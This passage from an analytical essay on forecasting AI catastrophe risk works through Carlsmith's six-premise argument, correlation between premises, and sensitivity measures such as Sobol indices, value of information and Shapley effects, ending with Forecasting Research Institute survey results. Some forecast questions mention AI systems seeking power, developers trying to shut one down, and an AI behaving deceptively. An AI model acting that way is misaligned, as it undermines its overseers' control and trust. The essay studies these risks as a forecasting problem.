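The Analytica model sets the covariance to zero, though its builders doubt that the true value is zero. Froolow also draws each answer independently and admits that the method is "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters".

In the two-premise example, suppose the probabilities are either both 90% or both 10%. The covariance is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 percentage points, so the forecast rises from 25% to 41%. The chain rule gives the same answer, as it did for the two valves. If the first premise is true, the probability of the second rises from 50% to 82%, and 50% × 82% is 41%.

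Leaving out the covariance is the same mistake as failing to update on earlier premises. If the later probabilities are already properly conditional on those premises, they include the covariance, and adding it again would count it twice.

If Carlsmith's figures leave out the covariance between premises, the correction might be modest. Suppose his 40% for premise 3 and his 40% for premise 5 each have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, with a correlation of 0.5. The covariance is then 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.02, which raises the product of the two premises from 16% to 18% and his overall forecast from 5.1% to 5.8%. If premise 4 had the same standard deviation and the same correlation with the other two, the forecast would be about 6.6%, assuming symmetric errors. Wider ranges or more correlated premises would raise it further.

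Correlation also changes the median. Suppose all six probabilities always rise and fall together, so that anyone who is too optimistic about one premise is too optimistic about all of them. The median of the product is then the product of the medians, and it stays at 5% however wide the ranges are. The fall to 0.75% therefore depends on assuming independence as well as on using the median.

Open Philanthropy had asked several reviewers of Carlsmith's report for their own probabilities, and the Analytica team entered them into the model. These answers implied a median risk of 9.15%, although a few reviewers rejected Carlsmith's six steps and so had no total. But when the team fitted a separate range to the answers for each premise and combined the ranges, the resulting curve implied that half of all experts would put the risk below about 1%. Drawing each premise independently creates imaginary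 experts who give one premise a high probability and the next a low one, which may account for some of the difference.

### Why the effect is real for the Fermi paradox

The Fermi paradox is the puzzle of why we see no sign of other civilizations when the galaxy has so many stars. Estimates of the number of civilizations usually multiply a series of factors, such as the share of stars with planets and the chance that life begins on a suitable one. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord illustrate the problem using an invented example. They multiply nine factors to get the chance that a star has a civilization, and each factor is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 0.2.

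If each factor is set to its average of 0.1, one star in a billion has a civilization. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have about 100 civilizations, and the chance that it has none is less than one in 10⁴³. But if the factors vary independently over their ranges, the galaxy is empty about 21% of the time. The mean is still 100 because a few outcomes with very many civilizations offset the many outcomes with almost none.

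Second-order uncertainty changes the answer here because Sandberg, Drexler and Ord are asking a different question from Carlsmith. They estimate the probability that the number of civilizations is zero, which depends on the low end of the distribution, so we can infer little about it from an average of 100. Carlsmith estimates the probability of a catastrophe, which is itself an average over the possible values of the risk.

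Froolow's simulation would suit a different question about AI, namely how likely it is that somebody who learned much more would put the risk below 3%. In the two-premise example with independent probabilities, the forecast is 25%, but a full investigation would lower it to 9% or less in three out of four cases and raise it to 81% in the other.

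## Which measures show that one assumption matters more than another?

Analysts can measure how much a premise matters in several ways, and the choice of measure affects how much the premises seem to differ in importance. Carlsmith's six probabilities (65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%), which multiply to 5.14%, serve as an example here. The example treats the premises as independent to make the measures easy to compare, although Carlsmith doesn't believe they are, and correlation can change the ranking.

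### Small changes in a probability

The simplest measure is the derivative, the rate at which the forecast P changes when one premise's probability p changes and the others stay fixed. In a conjunctive model with independent premises, P is p multiplied by all the other probabilities, so the derivative is the product of those others:

dP/dp = P / p

When the forecast P is the product of the premise probabilities, its derivative with respect to one premise's probability p is P / p. For premise 3 this is 5.14% / 40%, or 0.128, so raising premise 3 from 40% to 41% raises the forecast by 0.128 percentage points. Raising premise 6 by one point adds only 0.054 points. P is the same for every premise, so the premise with the smallest p has the largest derivative. In a disjunctive model with independent premises, the derivative is (1 − P) / (1 − p), so the most probable premise has the largest derivative.

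These rankings treat a percentage point as the same size of change everywhere, which is debatable. Reducing any premise's probability by a tenth of its value also reduces the forecast by a tenth, so all six premises matter equally in proportional terms. On the log-odds scale, the derivative becomes P(1 − p), and premise 3 matters 12 times as much as premise 6 instead of 2.4 times. Going from 95% to 96% is a larger change on that scale than going from 40% to 41%, because it removes a fifth of the remaining doubt rather than a sixtieth.

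The derivative also doesn't distinguish premises that nobody doubts from the others. The premise that the world will keep making computer chips, with a probability of 99%, would have a derivative of 0.051, almost the same as premise 6.

### Setting a premise true or false

Reactor engineers often replace the small change with a large one. Birnbaum importance is the difference between the forecast if the premise is true and the forecast if it is false:

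Birnbaum importance = P(outcome | premise true) − P(outcome | premise false)

For premise 3, this difference is 12.8% minus zero, which equals the derivative. The two are equal in any model with independent yes-or-no premises, because the forecast rises in a straight line as one probability goes from 0 to 100%.

Vesely, Davis and colleagues (1983), in *Measures of Risk Importance and Their Applications*, a report for the NRC, defined two ratios that engineers still use. Risk achievement worth is how many times higher the risk would be if a component had failed. Risk reduction worth is how many times lower it would be if the component could never fail. A failed component corresponds to a true premise, so for a scenario risk model:

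Risk achievement worth = P(outcome | premise true) / P

Risk reduction worth = P / P(outcome | premise false)

The report recommends risk reduction worth for choosing what to improve, and risk achievement worth for choosing what to maintain. The two measures can rank parts differently, as in a hypothetical plant that has an accident if both its pumps fail or its tank bursts. Each pump has an independent one in 100 probability of failing, and the tank has a one in a million probability of bursting. Making one pump perfect would reduce the risk about 100-fold, while making the tank perfect would reduce it by only 1%. But a burst tank would raise the risk about 9,900-fold, compared with 99-fold for a failed pump. Engineers should therefore improve a pump first, but take the most care to maintain the tank.

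In Carlsmith's argument, a premise's risk achievement worth is 1/p, where p is the premise's probability. It is 2.5 for premises 3 and 5, and 1.05 for premise 6. Risk reduction worth can't rank the premises, because it is infinite for all six. Adding Carlsmith's extra percentage point or two for other routes to catastrophe makes it finite, but it is still the same for every premise, about 4.4 if those routes add 1.5 points.

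Engineers often use a close relative of this ratio called Fussell-Vesely importance, which is roughly the share of the risk that comes from minimal cut sets containing the component. Laitonen and Niemelä (2014), in *Analyzing system changes with importance measure pairs*, give the conversion:

Risk reduction worth = 1 / (1 − Fussell-Vesely importance)

A gateway assumption belongs to every minimal cut set, so its Fussell-Vesely importance is 100%. The measure is therefore useful for identifying gateways but not for finding the decisive one, since they all get the same score.

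Plant operators also use these measures to sort equipment into categories, but the thresholds are hard to justify. In *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2000), the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards told the NRC that some plants gave a component the highest rating if its Fussell-Vesely importance exceeded 10%, among other criteria. By that rule, all six of Carlsmith's premises and the chip premise would get the highest rating. The committee called the definition of importance "somewhat arbitrary" and said nobody knew how the thresholds related to the risk of core damage.

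It also warned that a group of components can matter even when no single member does. Suppose an outcome can be reached by three independent routes, each 90% likely to succeed. Closing one lowers the forecast only from 99.9% to 99%, but closing all three lowers it to zero. An analyst who tested the routes one at a time would conclude that none of them mattered much.

### Shares of the variance

None of these measures directly accounts for how uncertain a premise is. Variance-based measures do. Let Y be 1 if the catastrophe happens and 0 if it doesn't, and let X be 1 if a particular premise is true and 0 if it is false. The variance of Y is P(1 − P), or 0.0487 for Carlsmith's forecast. The first-order Sobol index, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol, is the share of this variance that learning X would remove on average:

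S = Var(E[Y | X]) / Var(Y)

E[Y | X] is the forecast after learning X. For premise 3 it has a 40% chance of being 12.8% and a 60% chance of being zero. The variance of that updated forecast is 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.128², or about 0.0040, which is 8.1% of 0.0487. The general formula for an independent conjunctive model is:

S = [P / (1 − P)] × [(1 − p) / p]

The six first-order indices add up to only about 24%. The other 76% comes from interactions, which are effects that depend on more than one premise together. In a conjunctive model, premise 3 affects the outcome only if all the other premises are true, so learning about premise 3 alone leaves most of the uncertainty.

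The total-order index includes a premise's interactions. It is the share of the variance that would remain, on average, if every other premise were known. Here it equals (1 − p) / (1 − P), which is 63% for premise 3. The six totals add up to 227% because each interaction counts towards every premise involved in it. *Sensitivity analysis-guided model reduction of a mathematical model of pembrolizumab therapy* (2025) notes that the totals add up to 100% only when the inputs' effects simply add together.

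*Variance-based global sensitivity analysis of numerical models using R* (2022) explains that analysts typically use the first-order index to rank inputs and the total-order index to find inputs that they can safely fix at one value. The chip premise has a total-order index of about 1%, so a modeler could assume that chip production will continue with almost no effect on the forecast.

The large share for interactions comes from treating the truth of each premise as uncertain. Suppose the modeler is instead uncertain what probability each premise should have, and gives each of Carlsmith's six figures a standard deviation of five percentage points. The first-order indices for the forecast then add up to 98%, leaving about 2% for interactions. Premises 3 and 5 account for about 31% each, premises 1 and 4 for 12% each, premise 2 for 8% and premise 6 for 5%. Interactions are small here because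 slight changes to several probabilities at once change the forecast by nearly the sum of their separate effects.

In this version, the ranking also depends on how wide the ranges are. If premise 2 had a standard deviation of 20 points and the others had 5, its first-order index would be four times that of premise 3, even though premise 2 is twice as probable. A modeler who gives every premise the same range by default therefore determines much of the ranking in advance.

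### Value of information

In decision theory, the value of information is the most someone should pay to learn an answer before deciding. *Sensitivity analysis in decision circuits* (2012) traces this idea to work by Howard and Raiffa in the 1960s. A forecaster with no particular decision in mind can instead measure how much uncertainty the answer would remove.

McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, a Forecasting Research Institute study of questions about AI risk, do this with entropy. The entropy of a yes-or-no forecast, in bits, is:

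H(P) = −P log₂ P − (1 − P) log₂ (1 − P)

It is 1 bit when the probability is 50%, and it falls to zero as the forecaster becomes certain either way. The value of learning whether a premise is true is the expected fall in entropy:

Value of information = H(P) − [p × H(P if true) + (1 − p) × H(P if false)]

Carlsmith's forecast of 5.14% has an entropy of 0.292 bits. If premise 3 is false, the forecast and its entropy are both zero. If it is true, the forecast is 12.8% and its entropy is 0.553 bits. Premise 3 has a probability of 40%, so the average entropy after learning whether it is true is 0.4 × 0.553, or 0.221 bits. Learning this is therefore expected to remove 0.071 bits, or 24% of the original 0.292 bits. The answer about premise 6 would remove about 1%, and the answer about chips about 0.3%.

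Confirming premise 3 would raise the forecast probability from 5.14% to 12.8%, which is closer to an even chance, so the entropy would nearly double. *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty with Information Theoretic Shapley Values* (2023) points out that one answer to a question can increase uncertainty, even though learning the answer can't increase it on average.

McCaslin and colleagues calculate the same quantity by another method, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far a new forecast is from the old one and is never negative. For premise 3 it is 0.063 bits if the premise is true and 0.076 bits if it is false, and the average, weighted by 40% and 60%, is again 0.071. (A footnote in *Conditional Trees* equates the divergence with the fall in entropy for a single answer as well. That is wrong here, since confirming premise 3 raises the entropy. Only the averages match.)

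They report the result as a percentage of the maximum to compare forecasters who start from very different probabilities. Someone who puts the risk at one in a million can expect at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of learning something that raises that estimate to 0.1%. Even an excellent question would remove few bits of uncertainty for this person, because there is so little to remove.

For premise 3, the first-order Sobol index is 8% and the entropy measure is 24%, but both come from the same calculation applied to different scoring rules. *Decision-theoretic reliability sensitivity* (Straub, Ehre and Papaioannou, 2021) shows that the first-order index is the value of information, as a share of the maximum, for someone whose loss grows with the square of the error. The Brier score, a common way of grading forecasts, is a squared error. Entropy gives the corresponding measure for the logarithmic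 score, which penalizes confident mistakes much more. Forecasters who agree on every probability can therefore disagree about the value of learning the answer to a question if they use different scores.

Both versions also assume that someone can find out for certain whether the premise is true, but real research usually leaves some doubt. Suppose a study of premise 3 is equally likely to change its probability from 40% to 30% or to 50%. The forecast would become 3.9% or 6.4%, and the study would remove only 0.8% of the entropy on average, compared with 24% if it settled the premise for certain. A premise with a high value of information may therefore still be a poor subject for research if no feasible study would change its probability much.

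### When the outcome is a date or a loss

When a model forecasts a quantity, such as the damage from cyberattacks or the year a technology arrives, whether an assumption is true can change the shape of the forecast without changing its average. Suppose a technology is equally likely to arrive at any time from 2040 to 2050 if a premise is true, and at any time from 2030 to 2060 if it is false. The average date is 2045 in both cases, so the premise's first-order Sobol index is zero. But the premise still matters to anyone planning for 2035, because the technology could arrive by then only if the premise is false.

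Measuring the distance between the two conditional distributions avoids this problem. A common measure is the total variation distance, the share of the probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. Here it is two-thirds, because 20 of the 30 years in the wider range lie outside the narrower one. For a yes-or-no outcome, this distance equals the absolute value of the Birnbaum importance.

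Emanuele Borgonovo's delta compares the forecast before learning the answer with the forecast afterwards, and averages over the possible answers:

δ = ½ E[ ∫ |f(y) − f(y | X)| dy ]

Here f(y) is the original distribution of the outcome and f(y | X) is its distribution once X is known. The integral adds up the gaps between the two curves, and the ½ keeps the result between 0 and 1. If D is the total variation distance between the "true" and "false" distributions, then for a yes-or-no premise:

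δ = 2p(1 − p) × D

The premise about the technology has a probability of 50%, so its delta is 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × ⅔, or one-third. If its probability were 99%, the distance would still be two-thirds, but delta would be only 0.013. For a yes-or-no outcome such as Carlsmith's, delta is also how far learning whether a premise is true would move the forecast on average, in either direction, which makes it one of the easier measures to explain. It is 6.2 percentage points for premise 3 and 0.5 for premise 6.

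Delta is especially useful for financial losses, where a few extreme cases can dominate the variance. *sensobol* (2021), a paper on software for calculating Sobol indices, cautions that variance may be a poor guide to uncertainty when the output's distribution is very lopsided or has several peaks. *A Review of Global Sensitivity Analysis Methods and a comparative case study* (2024) notes that delta also stays the same if the modeler measures losses on a logarithmic scale instead of in dollars. An assumption's share of the variance generally changes with the scale.

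The measures can disagree about which input comes first. *Quantile based global sensitivity measures* (2016) reports the results for a test model with three inputs:

| Input | First-order Sobol index | Total-order Sobol index | Delta |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.09 |

Input 1 ranks first by the total-order index, and input 2 ranks first by the first-order index and delta. Input 3 has no first-order effect, but leaving it out of the model would be a mistake. Delta can take too many runs to estimate if the model is slow or has many inputs, because it requires estimating whole distributions.

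### Choosing a measure

For Carlsmith's premises, treated as independent, the results are as follows. Each figure applies to one premise, not to the pair.

| Measure | Premises 3 and 5 (40%) | Premises 1 and 4 (65%) | Premise 2 (80%) | Premise 6 (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Derivative, also Birnbaum importance | 0.128 | 0.079 | 0.064 | 0.054 |
| Fall in the forecast if p falls by a tenth of its value | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
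| Risk achievement worth | 2.50 | 1.54 | 1.25 | 1.05 |
| Risk reduction worth | Infinite | Infinite | Infinite | Infinite |
| First-order Sobol index | 8.1% | 2.9% | 1.4% | 0.3% |
| Total-order Sobol index | 63.2% | 36.9% | 21.1% | 5.3% |
| Value of information (share of maximum entropy) | 24.3% | 11.3% | 5.8% | 1.3% |
| Delta (average change in the forecast, in percentage points) | 6.2 | 3.6 | 2.1 | 0.5 |

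Every measure that separates the premises ranks them in the same order, but the gaps differ greatly. Premise 3 matters 2.4 times as much as premise 6 by the derivative, 18 times as much by value of information, and 28 times as much by the first-order Sobol index. The choice of measure would therefore greatly change how someone divides a research budget between these two premises.

Value of information is the natural measure for deciding where to do research, and it is better to calculate it for a specific decision if there is one. Suppose a government will adopt a costly safeguard only if it puts the risk above 10%. Confirming premise 3 or premise 5 would raise the forecast to 12.8%. Confirming any other single premise would leave it below 10%, and refuting one would strengthen the case for doing nothing. Research on premise 1 alone would therefore have no value for this decision, even though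 it could remove 11% of the entropy. But confirming premises 1 and 4 together would raise the forecast to 12.2%, so researching both may be worthwhile even though researching either alone is not.

Straub, Betz and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support*, found the same thing in real engineering models. In Switzerland, how fast the rock is rising strongly affects the probability that erosion will expose buried nuclear waste within a million years. But one of the three candidate sites had the lowest probability of exposure at every plausible rate, so learning the rate would not have helped to choose between them on that criterion.

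Their other case was an illustrative decision about a flood basin on the Danube, with an expected net benefit of €6.8 million. Learning how much indirect damage floods cause was worth up to €215,000, while learning the true heights of the dikes was worth about €200. Lowering the discount rate from 2% to 1% raised the expected net benefit to €27.7 million, and the value of learning either fell to practically zero because neither was likely to stop the project any longer. The Sobol indices did not change, so a modeler who looked only at them would have kept recommending research that was unlikely to affect the decision.

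The choice of where to intervene depends on each premise's derivative multiplied by how far an action could change its probability. Suppose better monitoring could reduce premise 4 from 65% to 50%, while a technical project could reduce premise 3 from 40% to 35%. Monitoring would lower the forecast by 1.2 percentage points and the technical project by 0.6, even though premise 3 has the larger derivative. Because the premises tie in risk reduction worth, there is also no reason to prefer ruling out the least probable one if another is cheaper to rule out.

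Risk achievement worth shows how much the forecast would rise if a premise came true, but a sign worth watching for must also be reasonably likely and appear early enough to act on. McCaslin and colleagues asked experts for events with at least a 10% chance of happening, because a sign that almost certainly won't appear has little expected value. Premise 5 ties for first place in the table but comes too late to be a warning, because by the time anyone could confirm it, nearly all of humanity would have lost power permanently. Premise 4, a trillion-dollar failure, would be a more useful warning. It would raise the forecast only from 5.1% to 7.9% if the premises were independent, but in reality it would also be strong evidence that premises 1 and 3 were true.

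## How does correlation change which assumption comes out on top?

The simplest way to test an assumption's importance is to change it, hold the others fixed and see how far the forecast moves. *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* describes this as the most popular kind of sensitivity analysis and gives a geometric proof of its weakness. UABDivulga (2016) explains that with ten inputs, the method leaves 99.75% of the possible combinations unexplored. The combinations it tests all lie within the largest ball that fits inside the box of possible values, and in ten dimensions that ball fills only 0.25% of the box.

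Correlation adds another problem, because changing one assumption would also change the others that the analyst holds fixed. The outcome needs A, B and C, the three premises that are each 90% likely in the hard world and 30% likely in the easy one. The chain rule gives the outcome a probability of 0.60 × 0.75 × 0.84, or 37.8%. An analyst who raises each factor to 100% in turn gets 63% for the first, 50.4% for the second and 45% for the third. But the three premises are interchangeable, so this ranking reflects only the order in which the modeler wrote them down.

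### Finding a premise true and making it true

The 63% and the 45% are correct answers to different questions. If a researcher finds out that A is true, the hard world becomes more likely, rising from 50% to 75%. That makes B and C more likely too, and the forecast rises to 63%. If somebody instead makes A true, whatever the world is like, this is no evidence about the world. The two worlds remain equally likely, and only B and C are still in doubt:

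P(outcome | do(A)) = 0.5 × 0.9² + 0.5 × 0.3² = 45%

The "do" is the computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation for an intervention. The middle figure, 50.4%, is calculated by treating the truth of B as evidence about C but not about A, so it is not the answer to either question.

*Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (Iooss and Prieur, 2017) treats fixing an input as observing its value, so fixing one input also shifts the inputs correlated with it. This suits a forecaster who has learned an input's value, but it can mislead a policymaker who plans to change that input, because changing it may not shift the others.

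The two questions can even produce opposite rankings. Suppose the outcome also needs a fourth premise, D, that no government halts the project. D has a probability of 70% and is unrelated to whether the world is hard. The forecast is now 26.5%.

| | Forecast if A is true | Forecast if D is true |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody finds it true | 44.1% | 37.8% |
| Somebody makes it true | 31.5% | 37.8% |

A matters more for gathering evidence, and D for deciding which safeguard would be worst to lose. If the premises were independent, A would come first for both purposes, with 25.2% against 21.6%. Risk achievement worth, the ratio engineers use to choose what to maintain, should therefore use the "makes it true" row.

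Some correlation remains under intervention. Carlsmith's premise 2, strong incentives to build powerful systems, makes premise 3 more likely, so a subsidy that created those incentives would also raise the probability of premise 3. Intervening on a premise affects the premises it causally influences, but not those correlated with it only through a shared cause.

How much an intervention helps prevent the outcome also depends on which world it works in. Suppose a safety project lowers the overall probability of A from 60% to 55%. If it works only in the hard world, cutting A from 90% to 80% there, the three-premise forecast falls by 4.05 percentage points. If it works only in the easy world, cutting A from 30% to 20% there, the forecast falls by 0.45 points. The reduction is nine times as large in the first case because 96% of the probability of disaster lies in the hard world. A measure based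 only on the overall probability of A would rate the two cases equally.

### What correlation can't reorder

There is a limit to how much correlation can change the ranking of gateway assumptions. The outcome can't happen without a gateway, so if X is a gateway:

P(outcome | X found true) = P(outcome) / P(X)

In a conjunctive model, the forecast falls to zero if any premise X turns out to be false. How much we learn from finding out whether X is true therefore depends only on the current forecast and the marginal probability of X. The least probable premise is always the most informative, however strongly the premises are correlated.

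The probabilities have to be marginal, though, which breaks the tie between Carlsmith's premises 3 and 5. Both are put at 40%, but each figure assumes that the earlier premises are true. Premise 5, that AI disempowers nearly all of humanity, has a marginal probability of only about 5.4%, plus a little for other routes. Finding it true would raise the forecast to as much as 95%. Premise 3 has a marginal probability of at least 20.8%, the chance that the first three premises are all true, so finding it true would raise the forecast to 25% at most.

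Premise 5 ranks first because it is almost the outcome itself. Correlation also makes premise 4, the trillion-dollar failure, a much stronger warning. If such a failure could happen only when the first three premises were true, learning that premise 4 is true would raise the forecast to 38%, compared with 7.9% if the premises were independent.

In models that mix AND and OR, correlation can reorder premises more freely. A premise on a minor route to the outcome may outrank others if its truth is good evidence that a premise on the main route is also true.

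### The node that nobody drew

In the three-premise example, learning whether A is true removes about 40% of the forecast's entropy on average, while learning whether the world is hard removes about 47%. The gap is wider on the squared-error scale of the first-order Sobol index, where the figures are 41% and 52%.

The shared cause does better because it affects all three premises at once. It still leaves plenty of doubt, since the outcome has only a 73% chance even in the hard world. The most useful question for a forecaster may be about something missing from the model. A modeler who included only A, B and C, with the right correlations, would get the right forecast, but the hard world would not appear in any ranking.

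A is informative in large part because it is evidence about whether the world is hard. Learning about A removes 40% of the original entropy, but only another 14% once the forecaster knows whether the world is hard. So the importance of a correlated premise depends on what the forecaster already knows.

### Dividing the credit

The Sobol indices become hard to interpret for the same reason. A, B and C each have a first-order index of 41%, and together these total 122%, although the total can't exceed 100% with independent inputs. Each premise's total-order index is 26%, lower than its first-order index, which is also impossible with independent inputs.

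*Measuring Variable Importance Using Proportional Inclusive Marginal Effects* (Cho and Joseph, 2026) gives the extreme case of a model that adds two perfectly correlated inputs. Both inputs have a total-order index of zero, because knowing either one is enough to predict the result. An analyst who used that index to decide which inputs to ignore might wrongly drop both.

The economist Lloyd Shapley dealt with a similar problem in 1953, when he worked out how to divide a team's earnings among its members. His method adds the members one at a time, records how much each one adds to the earnings, and averages over every possible order. Art Owen, a statistician, applied this to the inputs of a model in 2014. The "earnings" of a set of inputs are the variance that learning them would remove on average:

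v(u) = Var(E[Y | X_u])

Here u is any set of inputs and Y is the outcome. *Shapley effects for global sensitivity analysis* (Song, Nelson and Staum, 2016) extended the analysis to dependent inputs and named each input's share its Shapley effect. These shares are never negative and always add up to the whole variance, even when the inputs are correlated (Owen and Prieur, 2016, *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*).

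In the remote clinic example, the grid has a 20% chance of failing and the generator has a 10% chance of being out of order. Because of storms, there is a 4% chance of both, so the variance of the outcome (whether both are down) is 0.04 × 0.96 = 0.0384.

Suppose we learn the generator's condition first. The chance of losing all power rises to 40% if the generator is out of order and falls to zero if it works. The variance of that updated forecast is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.4², or 0.0144, which is 37.5% of the total. Learning the grid's condition then determines whether all power is lost, so the grid accounts for the other 62.5%. If we learn about the grid first instead, a grid failure raises the forecast to 20%. The grid then accounts for 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.2², or 0.0064, which is 16.7% of the total, and the generator accounts for the other 83.3%.

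| | Generator's share | Grid's share |
|---|---|---|
| Generator first | 37.5% | 62.5% |
| Grid first | 83.3% | 16.7% |
| Average (Shapley effect) | 60.4% | 39.6% |

Owen and Prieur give a shortcut for dividing the variance between two inputs. The input that explains more alone gets half the variance plus half the difference between what the two explain alone, and the other input gets the rest. The generator explains 37.5% alone and the other input explains 16.7%, so the generator's share is ½ × (100% + 37.5% − 16.7%), or 60.4%.

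If the two failures were independent, the generator's share would be 55% and the grid's 45%. The storms therefore roughly double the generator's lead, from about 10 percentage points to 21. Readers can't infer this increase from the generator's 60.4% alone because, as *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) notes, Shapley effects can't separate dependence between inputs from interaction within the model.

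### Credit for inputs that do nothing

A more serious objection is that an input can get credit without affecting the outcome. Iooss and Prieur consider a model whose output simply equals its first input. The model doesn't use the second input, but the two inputs have a correlation of ρ, and both follow a bell curve. The second input's Shapley effect is ρ²/2, so a correlation of 0.9 gives it about 40% of the credit. It gets this credit because knowing it helps to predict the output when the first input is not yet known.

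Herin, Il Idrissi and colleagues (2022), in *Proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis*, call this problem "Shapley's joke". Their alternative, the proportional marginal effect, also averages over orders, but weights them unequally so that an input gets nothing if the others already determine the output. In an example from Cho and Joseph, an input with a coefficient of 0.001 has a correlation of 0.9 with an input whose coefficient is 1. The input with the smaller coefficient has a Shapley effect of 20% and a proportional marginal effect of 0.00005%.

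In a scenario risk model, however, the proportional marginal effect can be worse than the Shapley effect. If the modeler adds the hard-or-easy node to the three-premise example as a fourth input, its Shapley effect is 21% and each premise's is 26%. Its proportional marginal effect is zero, because A, B and C together already determine the outcome. That zero is badly misleading if the node stands for whether alignment is hard, since making alignment easier would lower the risk. It is right if the node stands for a survey of researchers who always know which world they are in, since changing their answers would not change the risk. Both measures use only the joint probabilities, which are identical in the two cases, so the modeler has to look at the direction of the arrows in the diagram to tell a cause from a symptom.

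*Shapley effects and proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis* (2023) recommends calculating both measures to give more confidence in the ranking. If the two measures differ for a shared cause, that is a reason to check the diagram rather than to drop the node.

Even the Shapley effect ranks the hard-or-easy node last of the four, although it is the most informative node to learn about first. The node gets no credit in any order where all three premises come before it. Shapley effects average over every order in which the answers might arrive, so they are a poor guide to what to research next, which depends on how much an answer would add to current knowledge.

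Duplicates also distort the shares. If the modeler lists the shared cause twice under different names, each copy gets 15%, so the cause's total share rises from 21% to 30% and each premise's share falls from 26% to 23%. Cho and Joseph note that when all of a model's inputs are perfectly correlated, each input gets an equal share of the credit, so each looks less important as the list grows.

### The cost of the calculation

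The work grows quickly with the number of inputs because the calculation involves every set of them. Six inputs have 63 non-empty sets, but 30 have more than a billion. Going through every order of the inputs takes even more work. Plischke, Rabitti and Borgonovo, in *Computing Shapley Effects for Sensitivity Analysis*, reduced the work for k inputs from k! × k to 2ᵏ, or from about 36 million to 1,024 for ten inputs. Song and colleagues instead sample orders at random, which gives an approximate answer.

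*Coupled unbiased MCMC for estimating Shapley effects under dependent inputs* (Hirono and Goda, 2026) describes a further difficulty that dependence creates in models where some inputs generate others. It is easy to draw a world at random and then draw the premises that follow from it. But the Shapley calculation also requires drawing a world that fits premises already fixed, and there may be no simple way to do that. With a handful of yes-or-no premises, a computer can avoid the problem by listing every combination. The problem is an obstacle for models like SaferAI's, whose inputs are continuous ranges.

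### Ranking correlated premises in practice

A modeler can avoid many of these problems by first sorting the premises into groups that are correlated internally but not with each other. Iooss and Prieur describe this strategy and object that a modeler may still need figures for individual inputs, but it works well as a first step. In the four-premise example, A, B and C form one group and D stands alone. The modeler can treat "A, B and C are all true" as a single premise with a probability of 37.8%, independent of D, and then apply the ordinary measures. Learning whether all three are true would remove 60% of the entropy, while learning about D would remove 20%.

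Testing premises jointly also shows whether they provide overlapping information. In the three-premise model, learning about both A and B removes 70% of the entropy, less than the 81% sum of their separate figures. If all three premises were independent, learning about both would remove 54%, slightly more than the sum of 50%. A joint figure below the sum suggests that part of the second study would repeat the first. *A Shapley–Owen Index for Interaction Quantification* develops a formal measure of such joint effects for dependent inputs.

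The modeler then adds the suspected shared cause as a node and ranks everything again, once for learning and once for intervening. Finally, the modeler repeats the ranking for a range of plausible correlations, keeping the marginal probabilities fixed. Herin and colleagues list this kind of check on the assumed input distributions as a separate task from ranking the inputs.

The table below measures the strength of the correlation by the probability of B if A is true, which runs from 60% (independence) to 87%. The middle three columns show how much of the entropy each answer would remove, and the last two show the forecast if somebody made the premise true.

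| Chance of B if A is true | Learn A | Learn the shared cause | Learn D | Make A true | Make D true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | 0% | 14% | 25.2% | 21.6% |
| 62% | 21% | 5% | 15% | 25.9% | 23.4% |
| 67% | 24% | 17% | 16% | 28.0% | 28.8% |
| 75% | 29% | 32% | 20% | 31.5% | 37.8% |
| 87% | 37% | 50% | 25% | 36.4% | 50.4% |

Learning about A beats learning about D in every row. This is always true in a conjunctive model when A is less probable than D, so the modeler can report that part of the ranking with confidence. The rest of the ranking depends on the correlation. Making D true becomes worse than making A true once the chance of B given A passes about 66%, and the shared cause becomes the best thing to learn about at roughly 72%.

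An expert who says 70% and one who says 75% would therefore choose different subjects to research. This hardly matters close to the threshold, because the two subjects are worth about the same there. But if the experts' answers ranged from 62% to 87%, the modeler should report that it is unclear which assumption ranks first, and ask more about how A and B are related before refining the probability of either.

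## Which assumptions have moved forecasts most when this was measured?

The rankings so far use either one author's probabilities or invented ones. In two small studies, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) instead asked groups of people how much particular events would change their minds about AI risk. One study was meant to find the most informative questions, and the other to find out why well-informed people disagree.

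### Seventy-five questions about extinction

In the conditional-trees study, McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, people with an unusually good record on short-term forecasts. Each spent about an hour naming events that would greatly change their estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100, with extinction defined to include a fall in the world's population below 5,000. Most of these events would raise the risk. The default dates for them were 2030, 2050 and 2070. The researchers turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions. One asked whether APS systems, as Carlsmith defines them, would exist by 2030, and Carlsmith himself would judge the answer.

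Because rating all 75 questions carefully would have taken too long, the superforecasters first spent about a minute on each. The researchers used these quick ratings and colleagues' guesses at the views of worried experts to shorten the list, then asked eight superforecasters to spend about 20 minutes on each remaining question. Eleven experts rated random selections from the shorter list, so each question received only four to six expert ratings. On average, the superforecasters put the risk of extinction at 0.25% and the experts at 17%.

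For each question, the raters estimated how likely the event was and how likely extinction would be if it happened. The researchers used these estimates to calculate the question's value of information, which is how much learning the answer would be expected to reduce entropy, as a percentage of the largest reduction possible. The table gives the averages for ten of the questions.

| Event | Superforecasters | Experts |
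|---|---|---|
| AI kills over a million people by 2050 without anyone intending it, and the world responds ineffectively | 6.34% | Not asked |
| AI systems shut many people out of bank accounts, elections, travel, the internet, housing or jobs by 2030 | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Revenue from deep learning, the technique behind modern AI, doubles every two years until 2030 | 1.68% | 0.64% |
| Developers try to shut down an expensive AI system by 2050 because it has sought power | 1.59% | 3.00% |
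| Experts judge by 2030 that an extinction-level pathogen is feasible and fairly cheap to make | 1.37% | 0.18% |
| An AI system from a leading company behaves deceptively by 2030 | 0.98% | 0.85% |
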